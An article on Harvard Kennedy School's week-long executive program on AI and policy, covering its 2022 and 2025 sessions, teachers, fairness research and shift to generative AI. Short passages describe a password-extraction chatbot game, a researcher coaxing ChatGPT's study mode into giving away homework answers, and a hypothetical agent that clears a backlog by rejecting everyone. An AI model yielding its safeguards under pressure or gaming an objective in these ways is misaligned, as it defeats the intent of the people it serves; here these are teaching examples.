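# Leading in Artificial Intelligence: Exploring Technology and Policy, an executive program at Harvard Kennedy School

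## What the program is, whom it is for and when it has run

Leading in Artificial Intelligence: Exploring Technology and Policy is a course of about a week on artificial intelligence (AI) and public policy. Harvard Kennedy School teaches it on campus in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to senior people from government, business and nonprofit organizations. Participants study how AI systems work and the legal, ethical and political questions around them, and receive a certificate rather than a degree. The school ran the program in July 2022 and in July 2025. It may well have run in other years, but the public record, most of it Harvard's own, has large gaps.

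### The school and its short courses

Harvard Kennedy School is Harvard University's graduate school of government and public policy. Most people know it for its master's degrees, which increasingly cover technology. In the fall of 2026, the school began a pilot concentration in technology policy for master's in public policy students, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Harvard Kennedy School Pilots Tech Policy Concentration for MPP Students* (2026).

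Executive education consists of short, non-degree courses for people who already have careers and do not want to stop work for a year or two. Harvard Kennedy School offers more than 40 of them, on campus, online or in a mix of the two, all designed and led by Harvard faculty. Most are for senior-level leaders, although a newer online line called HKS Access takes professionals at any career stage. The courses tend to last a week, whatever the subject, and the Harvard University catalogue of short courses lists that length for the school's on-campus programs on decision making, on leadership in crises and on women and power.

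Participants receive a certificate. To list it on LinkedIn, Harvard Kennedy School advises them to choose "Other" as the type of degree and write "Certificate in", followed by the name of the course. The program also counts toward an Executive Certificate, which people earn by completing several programs. The Executive Certificate in Technology and Public Leadership requires two technology programs and one leadership program within two years, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Stay Agile in a Changing World*.

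Harvard Kennedy School argues for teaching officials about technology on the grounds that technical and policy knowledge do little good when different people hold them. In its plan for the next decade, the school warns that a policymaker without technical knowledge "writes rules for systems they don't understand", while a technologist who knows no policy builds tools with unintended consequences. It wants to train 600 public sector technologists and 6,000 technologically informed public leaders over ten years. Jeremy Weinstein, the school's dean, made a related point in a conversation, published by the school, with Sharad Goel, the professor who now leads the AI program. In Weinstein's view, anyone who hopes to change how a government delivers a service needs to know the policy area and how its institutions function. The plan dates from 2026, though, and its measures are changes to degree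 teaching, so it is a better guide to the school's present thinking than to the origins of the executive program, which was already running in 2022.

### Machine learning, generative AI and two related terms

Artificial intelligence is a loose name for software that does things people would otherwise need their own intelligence to do. Much of the AI that officials encounter today uses machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules. For example, a tax agency with too few auditors might have a file of old returns that shows whether an audit of each one found fraud. A learning program starts with a more or less arbitrary formula for scoring returns, compares its scores with the known outcomes, adjusts the formula to reduce the errors, and repeats this until the scores stop improving. The agency then runs the formula on this year's returns and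 sends its auditors to the ones with the highest scores.

But the old file contains only the returns that somebody chose to audit. If auditors used to go mostly after small restaurants, the file is full of fraud by small restaurants, and the formula will keep selecting them for audit. Better mathematics alone will not correct this bias. Someone also has to decide what a fair selection would look like, which makes this as much a policy problem as a technical one.

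Generative AI is the part of machine learning whose systems produce text, images or other content on request. The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT learns by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, and is then trained further to make its answers more useful. A city housing office might give the chatbot a forty-page regulation and ask for a one-page letter to tenants in plain Spanish. The draft arrives in seconds, but it may contain a deadline that isn't in the regulation, because the system produces plausible text and a plausible deadline looks just like a real one. The tax agency can count how many of its flagged returns turn out to be fraudulent, but the housing office needs someone who knows the rules to check the letter.

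An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a browser or code. A chatbot might draft a letter to a tenant, while an agent could look up the tenant's file, fill in a form and send it. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims people intend. This is hard because people have to put their aims into words or into something a computer can measure, and a system can satisfy the wording or the measure without doing what they meant. An agent told to clear a backlog of housing applications could do so by rejecting everyone.

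### How the teaching works

On its program page, Harvard Kennedy School promises lectures, workshops, small group discussions and a good deal of learning from other participants, all grounded in the case method. This method teaches through discussion of a real decision that someone had to make. Participants typically read the case beforehand. It might describe a mayor whose police chief wants to buy face-recognition cameras, giving the facts the mayor had but not the outcome. In class, the teacher asks people what they would have done, presses them on their answers and lets those who disagree argue it out. The method depends heavily on who takes part, because a former mayor and a camera engineer will get more out of such a case together than either would alone.

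It is unclear how much of the week goes to cases. The detailed timetable for one session, Harvard Kennedy School's *Leading in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has only one class with "case study" in its title, though other teachers may also have used cases. Study groups met at 8:00 a.m., an hour before the first class. From Monday to Thursday there were four ninety-minute classes a day, with discussion groups over lunch. Friday had one more class, followed by reports from the groups and a wrap-up that ended at 1:30 p.m. In total, there were 17 classes, or about 25 hours of teaching, plus about four and a half hours of study groups.

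The school also arranged a welcome session and dinner on Sunday, a networking dinner on Tuesday, and a closing dinner at the Harvard Faculty Club on Thursday. Participants received their certificates at the closing dinner, the night before the last class. Participants attended on campus, but three of the teachers taught over Zoom.

By 2025 participants were spending some of their time using and building AI systems. The Philippine Consulate General in New York's *Philippine Delegates Participate in Harvard's Global AI Leadership Program* (2025) describes a week of case studies, expert panels and simulations. Joanne Sweeney, an Irish author and trainer in public sector marketing, announced her place on the program in a podcast episode, *I'm Going to Harvard*, and then reported from it daily. *Harvard AI Diaries Day 1* mentions a challenge that involved "beating Gandalf", probably the public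 game of that name by the security company Lakera, in which players try to talk a chatbot into giving up a password. On the third day participants built their own AI assistants (*Harvard AI Diaries Day 3*), and on the last day Sweeney presented hers, an assistant for political communications, to the class (*Harvard AI Diaries Day 5*).

The cases had changed as well. In *Harvard AI Diaries Day 4*, Sweeney mentions a discussion of The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over the use of the newspaper's articles to train AI. This was an odd choice for the case method because nobody knew in July 2025 how the lawsuit would end. These short episode notes by one enthusiastic participant are good evidence that the sessions took place, but poor evidence of how the week was divided between hands-on work and ordinary lectures.

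### Intended participants

The school is looking for senior professionals who influence the adoption of AI or machine learning, whether they shape products, policies or services. On the program page Harvard Kennedy School puts senior leaders in government and the military at the top of its list of ideal participants. The rest of the list takes in:

- chief technology, information, data and security officers, and other top executives
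- entrepreneurs
- product developers and engineers
- elected officials, and leaders of civic, social and political organizations
- professionals in healthcare, financial services, transportation, utilities, education and criminal justice

The intended audience is broad for a school of government, and includes a software engineer at a bank as well as a colonel. Some signs suggest that public servants are still the core of it. The school notes that the program aligns with the Executive Core Qualifications, the leadership standards the US government uses to choose its senior career officials, and quotes a former participant on applying the lessons "for the benefit of my Agency". Sweeney described the 2025 class as public sector leaders, although her own job is training marketers.

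The program's intended audience seems to have stayed the same as the course changed. ShortCoursesPortal's *Leading in Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in an online course directory, gives the same list of intended participants with what looks like an older description of the program, which has a lower fee and doesn't mention generative AI.

### Sessions on record

Two sessions have firm dates, July 17–22, 2022 and July 13–18, 2025. Both ran from Sunday to Friday, which matches the six-day length listed on ShortCoursesPortal. The only source for the launch is a page with a promotional video, *Jim Waldo Discusses Leading in Artificial Intelligence*. In the table, "faculty chair" means the professor who leads an executive program. "Unknown" means that no source settles the point, so the program may still have run that year.

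| Year | Dates | Length | Faculty chair | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Unknown; possible launch | Unknown | Unknown | Promotional video, *Jim Waldo Discusses Leading in Artificial Intelligence* |
| 2022 | July 17–22 | Six days | Unknown; Jim Waldo opened and closed the week | Schedule, Harvard Kennedy School |
| 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
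| 2025 | July 13–18 | Six days | Unknown | News release, Philippine Consulate General in New York |
| 2026 | Unknown; registration deadline probably May 17 | Unknown | Probably Sharad Goel | Catalogue, Harvard University; program page, Harvard Kennedy School |
| 2027 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |

The program's launch date is the least certain detail. In the two-and-a-half-minute video, Jim Waldo, a computer scientist who teaches at the school, talks about the program. The page is undated and labels the video only "3 years ago". It also lists a TED talk by the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni that came out in late 2023, so the page is from then or later and the video is probably from about 2021, though that estimate could easily be off by a year. The video is weak evidence for a session in 2021, because a school can film an advertisement months before the first class meets, or for a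 class that never meets.

The same page lists five very short clips, apparently by one participant, one for each day from the first to the fifth. The clips are also undated. They could be from 2023 or 2024, which would fill a gap in the table, but they could just as well be from July 2022.

The evidence for a 2026 session is better. The Harvard University catalogue lists the program at $11,700 and says "Register by May 17", without giving a year. The year is most likely 2026, because Harvard Kennedy School lists the program under upcoming sessions on a page that also offers its 2026 program guide. A mid-May deadline would suit another week in July. Goel's place in the table is also an inference, based on the program page that names Goel as faculty chair and gives the same fee as the catalogue. The school was selling places, but it is unknown whether the class met or on which days.

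## The 2022 program: machine learning, ethics and regulation

In July 2022 the program was mainly a course on machine learning. About half of its classes covered how the technology works and what it can do, and most of the others covered ethics and policy. Harvard Kennedy School's schedule lists only class titles, teachers and times, so the themes in the table below are judgments based on those titles.

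### The week, class by class

| Day | Class | Teacher | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | AI and Ethics | Mathias Risse | Ethical |
| | Tech Basics (I) | Jim Waldo | Technical |
| | Tech Basics (II) | Hanspeter Pfister | Technical |
| | AI and Conservation | Lily Xu | Technical |
| Tuesday | Visualization | Martin Wattenberg | Technical |
| | ML Case Study | Finale Doshi-Velez | Technical |
| | Strength and Limitations of Statistical Thinking | Joe Blitzstein | Technical |
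| | Design of Equitable Algorithms | Sharad Goel | Ethical |
| Wednesday | Privacy and Data Sets | Jim Waldo | Ethical |
| | Issues in Critical Thinking and AI | Michael Smith | Technical |
| | Regulating Algorithms | Chris Bavitz | Policy |
| | AI Policy in Industry | Irene Solaiman | Policy |
| Thursday | Governance and AI | Jim Waldo | Policy |
| | Value Alignment and AI | Ariel Procaccia | Ethical |
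| | AI and Humans | Elena Glassman | Technical |
| | Is Data Science a Cargo Cult | Edlyn Levine | Technical |
| Friday | The Future of AI | Jim Waldo | General |
| | Group Report Outs | Jim Waldo | General |

On Tuesday, shuttle buses left the hotel for the study groups between 6:45 and 7:45 a.m., Goel finished the last class at 5:30 p.m., and the networking dinner lasted until 8:00 p.m. Monday and Wednesday evenings were free.

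The timetable had 18 slots, 17 for classes and one for the group reports, totaling 27 hours. Nine slots were technical, four were ethical and three were about policy, while the two on Friday fit none of these themes. Some of the sorting is debatable. The classes on conservation, critical thinking, AI and humans, and cargo cults count as technical only because their titles seem to be more about what AI can do or show than about right and wrong. Privacy could just as well count as policy.

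The three policy classes ran back to back, from Wednesday afternoon to Thursday morning. They came after seven of the nine technical classes, so participants already knew something about the technology when they discussed regulating it. Ethics was taught before any of the technical classes, at 9:00 on Monday. That order may have been deliberate, or it may have depended on when Risse, who taught over Zoom, was available.

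No title mentions generative AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, four months after the session. Software that could write passable text already existed and may well have come up in The Future of AI, but it was not yet a reason for senior officials to attend a week-long program. Harvard Kennedy School later listed the kinds of AI people had lived with until then, including targeted advertisements, assistants such as Siri, and algorithms that suggest bail amounts.

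### Jim Waldo

Waldo opened and closed the week, taught four of the classes, and took the group reports. None of the other 13 teachers had more than one class. Waldo was therefore probably the faculty chair in 2022, although the schedule doesn't list one.

Jim Waldo turned to policy after more than 30 years as a software engineer in industry, according to Lawfare's page *Jim Waldo*. Waldo, who has a doctorate in philosophy, helped develop the Java programming language at Sun Microsystems and was the technical architect of Jini, a Java-based system for spreading a program's work over several computers. Harvard later made him its first chief technology officer, and he became a professor of computer science and technology policy there.

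Before the program, Waldo co-chaired a National Academies study of privacy and co-edited its report, according to Coursalytics' *James Waldo*. A notice reposted as Excel Africa's *Applications Open* lists him as faculty chair of the school's cybersecurity program in January 2020. Like the AI program, it ran from Sunday to Friday and brought technologists and policymakers together.

### Equitable algorithms

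What Goel taught on Tuesday afternoon is unknown, but his published work on the subject is extensive. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, criticize three popular definitions of a fair algorithm:

- Anti-classification: the algorithm ignores protected traits such as race and gender.
- Classification parity: some measure of error, such as the false-positive rate, is equal across groups.
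- Calibration: people with the same risk score turn out the same way equally often, whatever their group.

Classification parity was at the center of a public dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that in Broward County, Florida, it had a higher false-positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones, meaning that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were more likely to have received a high score. Many readers took this as proof of bias. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that such a gap can appear even when a court applies the same standard to everyone.

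In an example with invented numbers, a judge must decide which defendants to detain before trial and has perfectly accurate estimates of their risk. Each defendant has either a 10% or a 40% chance of committing a violent crime if released. The judge detains anyone whose risk is above 25%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| At 40% risk, detained | 500 | 200 |
| At 10% risk, released | 500 | 800 |
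| Would reoffend if released (base rate) | 250 (25%) | 160 (16%) |
| Would not reoffend | 750 | 840 |
| Detained, but would not reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| False-positive rate | 300 ÷ 750 = 40% | 120 ÷ 840 = 14% |

A harmless member of group A is almost three times as likely to be jailed as a harmless member of group B, although the judge used the same threshold for both groups. The scores are also calibrated, since in each group 40% of the people at the higher level would reoffend. The gap arises because group A has more people above the threshold, and 60% of them would not reoffend.

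To equalize the two rates, the judge could either raise group B's rate to 40%, which would mean jailing another 240 people whose risk is just 10%, or lower group A's rate to 14%. Lowering group A's rate would mean releasing about 320 people at 40% risk, nearly 130 of whom would commit a violent crime.

Corbett-Davies and Goel derive the 25% threshold from the harm of detaining someone, *c*, and the benefit of preventing a crime, *b*. Detention makes sense when the person's risk is at least *c* ÷ *b*, so a society willing to detain four people to prevent one crime has a threshold of 25%. In the Broward County data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offenses. Equal false-positive rates would require two thresholds, 17% and 31%. One sentence in the paper assigns these to the wrong groups, but the 17% must be for white defendants because the paper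 concludes that they would face too strict a standard.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also criticize the other two definitions. Women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffend about as often as men with a score of five, so a program that ignores gender overstates women's risk. Calibration does not rule out deliberate discrimination. A bank could turn down creditworthy Black applicants from poor neighborhoods by scoring applicants on zip code alone and ignoring their incomes, and the scores could still be perfectly calibrated.

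The case for a single threshold depends on accurate risk estimates. Courts observe arrests rather than crimes, so if police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, a model trained on arrests will overstate their risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this, and suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, where they think the distortion is smaller. They also concede that different thresholds could be right if detention harms one group more than another. A gap in false-positive rates is poor evidence of discrimination, but an algorithm with such a gap may still discriminate.

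Seven months after the session, Goel and three co-authors published *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023), which has almost the same title as his class. The paper applies the argument to diabetes screening, which is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 1.5%. A model that ignores race underestimates the risk of Asian patients, and nearly 14% of them would miss a screening that should benefit them. About 9% of white patients would get a screening that isn't worthwhile. Including race in the model corrects both errors, though the paper acknowledges that doing so may also encourage the belief that racial groups are inherently different.

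Diabetes screening is an easy case because the country can afford to screen everyone who needs it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also consider free rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and face arrest. In their simulation, Black residents live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. Spending a fixed budget to get the most people to court produces 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half the rides produces 710. Only 19% of the 144 Americans surveyed chose the policy with the most appearances. Statistical definitions of fairness can't settle whether the even split is worth 20 fewer appearances, so people like those who attend the program have to decide.

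### Value alignment as a vote

On Thursday, Procaccia, a computer scientist now at Harvard, taught Value Alignment and AI. He works on social choice theory, the mathematics of turning many people's preferences into one decision. The theory is relevant to alignment because people disagree about what an AI system should do, and there is no agreed list of correct principles to give programmers.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), which Procaccia co-wrote, proposed settling such disagreements by vote. Its test case was a self-driving car that has lost its brakes and must hit somebody. The votes came from the Moral Machine website, where 1.3 million people had made 18 million choices between pairs of accidents.

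For each voter, the researchers estimated the weight they gave to 23 features of an accident, including the number of victims, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. They then averaged the weights across all voters. In an emergency, the car would use these averages to score each available outcome and choose the best. This is much faster than running a million individual models, which the car would not have time to do. Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that the average model's top choice would be a winner under all the common voting rules if that model replaced the individual ones, so there is no need to choose between the rules.

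In a check of the shortcut on 3,000 dilemmas, the average model picked the same outcome as a vote based on the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures show that averaging loses little, but not whether the voters were right or whether the individual models, each based on only about 14 answers, were accurate. In a simulation with invented voters, 30 answers per voter were enough to find the correct winner 84.3% of the time.

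A smaller application looks more useful for a public manager. Procaccia and others used the same approach with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that decides which of several hundred organizations gets each food donation. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Unlike visitors to the website about runaway cars, these voters knew the work and were affected by the results.

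Voting still leaves the hardest choices to whoever organizes the vote. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) raises the objection that social choice cannot settle whose views should count, how to measure them or how to combine them. The Moral Machine data, for example, includes the victims' gender and profession, so somebody had to decide that a car might take these into account.

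*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Procaccia co-wrote, explains that the same issue arises in training chatbots. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers is better, train a model to predict their choices, and use the model's scores to adjust the chatbot. When people disagree, this amounts to an election. With unlimited data and no constraints on the scores, the method ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative, which is known as the Borda rule.

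Suppose 55 people rank three answers A, B, C and 45 people rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to either of the others. But B beats A with 45% of the people and C with all of them, an average of 72.5%, while A averages 55%. The standard method therefore ranks B first, though A would have won if C had not been on the list. A developer who uses this method has chosen a voting rule, the Borda rule, probably without noticing. Supporters of the rule like that it tends to favor compromise, while critics complain that it rewards blandness.

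### Is data science a cargo cult?

The last class on Thursday had a title that compared data science to a cargo cult. Edlyn Levine, a research associate in physics at Harvard and the chief science officer of America's Frontier Fund, taught it. Levine's 2023 essay *Cargo Cult AI* developed the comparison, but applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, rather than to data science in general.

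The physicist Richard Feynman coined the phrase "cargo cult science" for work that looks like science but lacks its rigor. He was referring to Pacific islanders who, after the Second World War, built copies of landing strips and control towers because they believed supply planes would then keep coming. The islanders had seen planes land at airstrips but did not realize that the planes had come because of the war.

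Levine worries that machine learning makes this mistake easy because it is so good at finding things that occur together. One program learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but did much worse on images from other hospitals. It had come to associate the disease with irrelevant details, such as a metal token placed on the patient before the X-ray. An official who had seen only the results from the first hospital might have bought the program.

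When interviewing researchers, Levine likes to ask whether one can work out the shape of a drum from its sound. Mathematicians proved in the 1990s that this is not always possible, because drums of different shapes can make exactly the same sound. Candidates often say it can be done with enough recordings to train a model. But a model trained on recordings of only one of two drums that sound the same will give the wrong shape for the other with high confidence, and more recordings of the first drum will not fix the error.

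The essay also argues that neural networks, the kind of software behind most modern AI, will probably never reason scientifically without new algorithms. That claim has held up poorly, and the drum was never good evidence for it. A human given only the recordings would fail too, because the recordings lack the necessary information. The problem is in the data, so a more capable model trained on the same X-rays could still learn to rely on the metal token.

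## The move to generative AI, 2023 to 2026

By July 2025 the program was mostly about generative AI. Participants studied how chatbots work, practiced writing instructions for them and built their own assistants. Much of this closely resembles a degree course that three of the school's teachers first taught in the spring of 2024. The program probably took the material from that course, although the school does not seem to have said so.

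### Old and new objectives

The directory ShortCoursesPortal still carries an earlier description of the program, which Harvard Kennedy School presumably wrote. The school's own copy seems to have disappeared. However, *HKS Faculty Webinar Series* (2023), the school's page for a November 2023 webinar, advertises tools to "better navigate the uncharted territory of AI", and the directory's description has almost the same phrase. The older description is therefore very likely genuine, and the school was still using at least its tagline in late 2023 or afterwards.

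The table compares the older aims with the current ones. The middle column gives the aims of the 2024 degree course, taken from Harvard Kennedy School's *About the Course* (2024).

| Subject | Older program description | 2024 degree course | Current program |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | Tell AI from machine learning and understand the uses of both | Explain at a conceptual level how generative AI works | Understand the basics of generative AI without the jargon |
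| Using it | None | Work more productively and learn more effectively with generative AI | Make organizations more productive and keep learning with generative AI |
| Public good | Learn how AI can serve the public good | Use generative AI responsibly to improve organizations and society | Explore responsible uses of AI that serve the public good |
| Policy | Examine governance frameworks, including what is and isn't working | Take part in debates on regulation, security, labor, misinformation and intellectual property | The same, word for word |
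| Collaboration | Bridge the gap between the technology and policy sectors | None | None |

The course and the program have an identical policy objective, with the same five topics in the same order, which is the best evidence of a link between them. The course most likely had the objective first, since its objectives date from spring 2024 and the program was still using its old tagline no more than a few months before that.

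The biggest addition is practical use. The older description was for people who would oversee AI or work with those who build it, and it did not promise to make anyone better at using AI. The policy objective also became more open-ended. Judging whether a governance framework works takes time, and in 2024 few frameworks for generative AI had existed long enough to judge.

The school also replaced "fairness, privacy, and bias" with "privacy and accuracy" in a sentence about what leaders must address if the public is to trust AI. The new wording suits chatbots, whose best-known fault is making things up, but courts and tax agencies still score people with the older kind of machine learning. Unequal false-positive rates, which Goel has written about at length, are as relevant to them as they were in 2022. The school still promises elsewhere in the description to sharpen participants' thinking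 about fairness, so it would be wrong to read too much into one sentence.

### The 2024 degree course

Goel dates the idea for the course to early fall 2023, according to Harvard Kennedy School. By then, several teachers were trying out generative AI in required courses, using tools such as StatGPT, a chatbot that helped master's students practice statistics. Students began coming to Goel's office hours to learn about the technology, and Goel realized that Harvard offered few other ways to learn about it. In the November webinar, Goel explained generative AI to people with no technical background. The following spring, Goel taught a short course on it with Dan Levy and Teddy Svoronos, who also teach public policy at the school.

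Svoronos worried that the people building AI saw its potential while the people who might regulate it weren't paying attention. If policymakers think the technology is no big deal, he said, "we are in deep trouble". Levy worried that the material would go out of date, so the teachers tried to favor lessons that would stay useful however AI developed.

In the catalogue entry, Harvard Kennedy School's *The Science and Implications of Generative AI*, the school promises case studies, simulations and projects. The teachers also put videos, readings and exercises online for free. This open version, Harvard Kennedy School's *The Science and implications of Generative AI* (2024), has 11 sessions in three units:

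- How generative AI works: an introduction, deep neural networks and the alignment problem (220 minutes)
- How to use it: writing prompts, customizing chatbots, deciding when AI is worth using, and a case study on political campaigns (340 minutes)
- What it means for society: risks, copyright, the future of work and misinformation (370 minutes)

By these listed times, less than a quarter of the course covers how the technology works, whereas half the slots in the program's 2022 week were technical. The course takes 15.5 hours, nearly ten hours less than an executive week like the one in 2022.

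Much of the teaching was hands-on. In the first session students tried to tell which university admissions essay an AI had written. In another exercise they acted as neurons in a deep neural network, where neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, often replacing a negative total with zero. For example, a student with weights of 0.5 and −1 who received 8 and 3 from two classmates would pass on 4 − 3 = 1. If the final number was too high, everyone would adjust their weights slightly and try again.

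The three teachers hoped to bring similar lessons into executive education. In the fall of 2024 they led a one-day version, Harvard Advanced Leadership Initiative's *2024 AI & Technology Deep Dive* (2024). They also chair a six-week online executive program that, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Generative AI*, covers the same 11 subjects in the same order and adds a closing session. The evidence that the residential program borrowed from the same material is indirect: the shared objectives, the shared teachers and the topics of the July 2025 week.

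### Next-word prediction

The open course concentrates on large language models, which learn to write by predicting the next word. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, uses the example "Mary had a little", which both most people and a trained model would continue with "lamb".

An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and arbitrary weights gives "lamb" a probability of roughly 1 in 50,000. During training, the software calculates a penalty based on the probability the model gave to the word that actually comes next, usually the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The penalty for "lamb" is about 10.8 at the start, and would be 0.7 at a probability of 50% and 0.1 at 90%. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

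The model learns grammar and facts during training because both help it predict the next word. In an example from CSET, a sentence stops just before the name of the actress who played Rose in *Titanic*, and a model that completes it correctly has in effect answered a question about the film's cast.

To write a whole letter, the model produces one word, adds it to the text and predicts again. Suppose a city housing office asks for a letter to a tenant, the draft has reached "You may appeal within", and the real deadline is 21 days. With invented numbers, the model's probabilities might look like this:

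| Next words | Regulation not in the prompt | Regulation in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 2% |
| 14 days | 20% | 1% |
| 60 days | 15% | 1% |
| 21 days | 5% | 95% |
| Anything else | 10% | 1% |

Chatbots commonly choose words at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Without the regulation, 19 letters in 20 would give the wrong deadline, because 30 days is a more common one. Pasting in the regulation would cut this to 1 in 20, but about 50 tenants would still get the wrong date if the office sent 1,000 letters. Setting the model to always choose the most likely words would fix the letters in the second column but make every letter in the first column wrong.

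The open course also covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and automatically adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

Language models are first trained to predict the next word, but that is a poor guide to the limits of what they can do. Developers then train the models further and connect them to search engines and other tools. Also, predicting the next line of a difficult calculation may require doing the calculation.

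### The week of July 2025

Sweeney's podcast notes contain the fullest account of the week. They cover five days, presumably Monday to Friday. The right-hand column of the table lists sessions on similar subjects from the 2024 degree course.

| Day | Topics in Sweeney's notes | Similar sessions in the 2024 course |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The science of generative AI, the ethics of training models, the Gandalf chatbot game | Introduction, deep neural networks |
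| 2 | Cargo cult AI, the limits of current models, prompting, agents, distilled models, privacy, human oversight | Writing prompts |
| 3 | Risks, including misaligned models, over-reliance, environmental damage and job losses; building AI assistants | The alignment problem, risks, customizing chatbots |
| 4 | Copyright, misinformation, agents, the future of work | Copyright, misinformation, the future of work |
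| 5 | Presenting the assistants | None |

Nine of the 11 sessions have a counterpart, in roughly the same order. The program also covered agents, distilled models, privacy and cargo cults, which don't appear in the course's session titles. Privacy and cargo cults were already topics in 2022. The Philippine Consulate General in New York lists energy use, regulation and AI governance as further topics, so governance was still on the agenda even though the current objectives don't mention it by name.

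Sweeney's *Harvard AI Diaries Day 2* notes that the prompting class covered chain of thought, in which the user asks the model to write out its steps before it answers. A model asked how many patients a clinic sees in five six-hour days, at 14 an hour, has to produce 420 in one step if it answers immediately. If it first writes that 14 × 6 = 84, the 84 becomes part of the text it is continuing, and it only has to multiply by five. Many newer models write out their steps without being asked, so the technique matters less than it did.

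Distilled models are trained to imitate larger ones. They are often less capable, but an agency may be able to run one on its own computers. This could be why they came up on the same day as privacy, since a hospital or tax office may not be allowed to send its files to an outside company.

Sweeney mentions misaligned models and over-reliance but doesn't explain what the class learned about them. Goel discussed both a year later with Jeremy Weinstein, Harvard Kennedy School's dean, in the school's *Policy Spotlight*. Goel's example of misalignment was ChatGPT's study mode, which is meant to help students work through a problem without giving them the answer. Playing a lazy student, Goel kept demanding the solution to a middle-school algebra problem. The chatbot refused at first, but gave away a bit more each time and soon supplied the answer.

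Goel divides alignment into two parts, deciding what we want an AI system to do and getting the system to do it. Ariel Procaccia's research on voting, which was probably the background to the 2022 alignment class, is about the first part. The study mode example is about the second, since OpenAI knew what it wanted and the chatbot still finished the homework assignment. The Gandalf game on the first day probably illustrated a similar problem. Goel considers alignment the most consequential open problem in AI and warns that other failures of this kind could do far more damage.

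Goel's example of over-reliance comes from a project with Maryland, which has a backlog of more than 70,000 issues with unemployment insurance claims. Goel's lab is building an assistant that helps officials apply the complicated rules, and a simulator in which new officials can practice interviews. New officials take about two years to learn the job. When a listener asked whether officials would gradually stop using their own judgment, Goel replied that nobody knows yet. The lab plans small pilots and then a large randomized trial.

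Goel pointed out that even a good result would not settle the matter, because a trial might show that claims move faster over six months but miss a slow loss of skill over several years. Junior officials may be most at risk, since they could come to depend on the assistant before they learn to tell when it is wrong. Goel has the same worry about the junior engineers in the lab, where coding assistants have made the team about ten times as fast.

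According to Sweeney, the class asked on the fourth day whether language models infringe copyright and whether anyone can own what they produce. The 2024 course splits the first question into two, one about training and one about output. A company might break the law by copying articles to train a model even if the model never repeats them, and a lawfully trained model might still reproduce a protected article. Ownership matters if, for example, a tourism board wants to stop others from copying its AI-made poster.

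The class also discussed the "liar's dividend", the benefit that people with something to hide get from convincing fakes. A minister caught on tape taking a bribe can claim that the recording is AI-generated, and the claim becomes more believable as fakes improve. Officials therefore need ways to prove that real recordings are authentic, as well as ways to detect fakes.

Sweeney's assistant for political communications is similar to material in the 2024 course, whose longest session covers uses of AI in campaigns, from social media to debate preparation. Sweeney works in communications, so this may be a coincidence. In the final episode, Sweeney describes early mornings and late nights, and says the people made the experience. Sweeney arrived with a solid grounding in AI, so this account is a limited guide to how a beginner would manage.

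### The class of 2025

Sweeney joined "72 public sector leaders", which would make a class of 73, but the consulate reports more than 80 participants. The consulate may have counted people who enrolled but did not attend, or Sweeney may have left out participants from business, but both explanations are guesses.

The consulate names seven participants from the Philippines, nearly a tenth of the class:

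- Two worked at the Department of Finance, one of them as its chief information officer.
- Three came from the central bank, including a member of its Monetary Board.
- One led reforms in government communications and behavioral policy.
- One was an army officer who had founded a nonprofit for digital safety and peacebuilding.

These are the kinds of people the school says it wants, and most are public servants. But a consulate has reason to highlight its own officials, and the jobs and nationalities of most other participants are unknown.

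### Teachers and the change of chair

The current program page lists Goel, the faculty chair, along with Finale Doshi-Velez, Edlyn Levine, Dan Levy and Teddy Svoronos. Goel, Doshi-Velez and Levine taught in 2022, while Levy and Svoronos came from the 2024 degree course. The list may well be incomplete, since the 2022 session had 14 teachers.

| Teacher | July 2022 | July 2025 | Program page, May 2026 |
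|---|---|---|---|
| Jim Waldo | Taught; probably chair | Named as a leader | Not listed |
| Hanspeter Pfister | Taught | Named as a leader | Not listed |
| Sharad Goel | Taught | Not named | Chair |
| Finale Doshi-Velez | Taught | Not named | Listed |
| Edlyn Levine | Taught | Not named | Listed |
| Dan Levy | Did not teach | Named as a leader | Listed |
| Teddy Svoronos | Did not teach | Named as a leader | Listed |

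The source for the 2025 column is the consulate, which names only four teachers. Levine probably also taught that year, since the second day included the cargo cult comparison from her essay.

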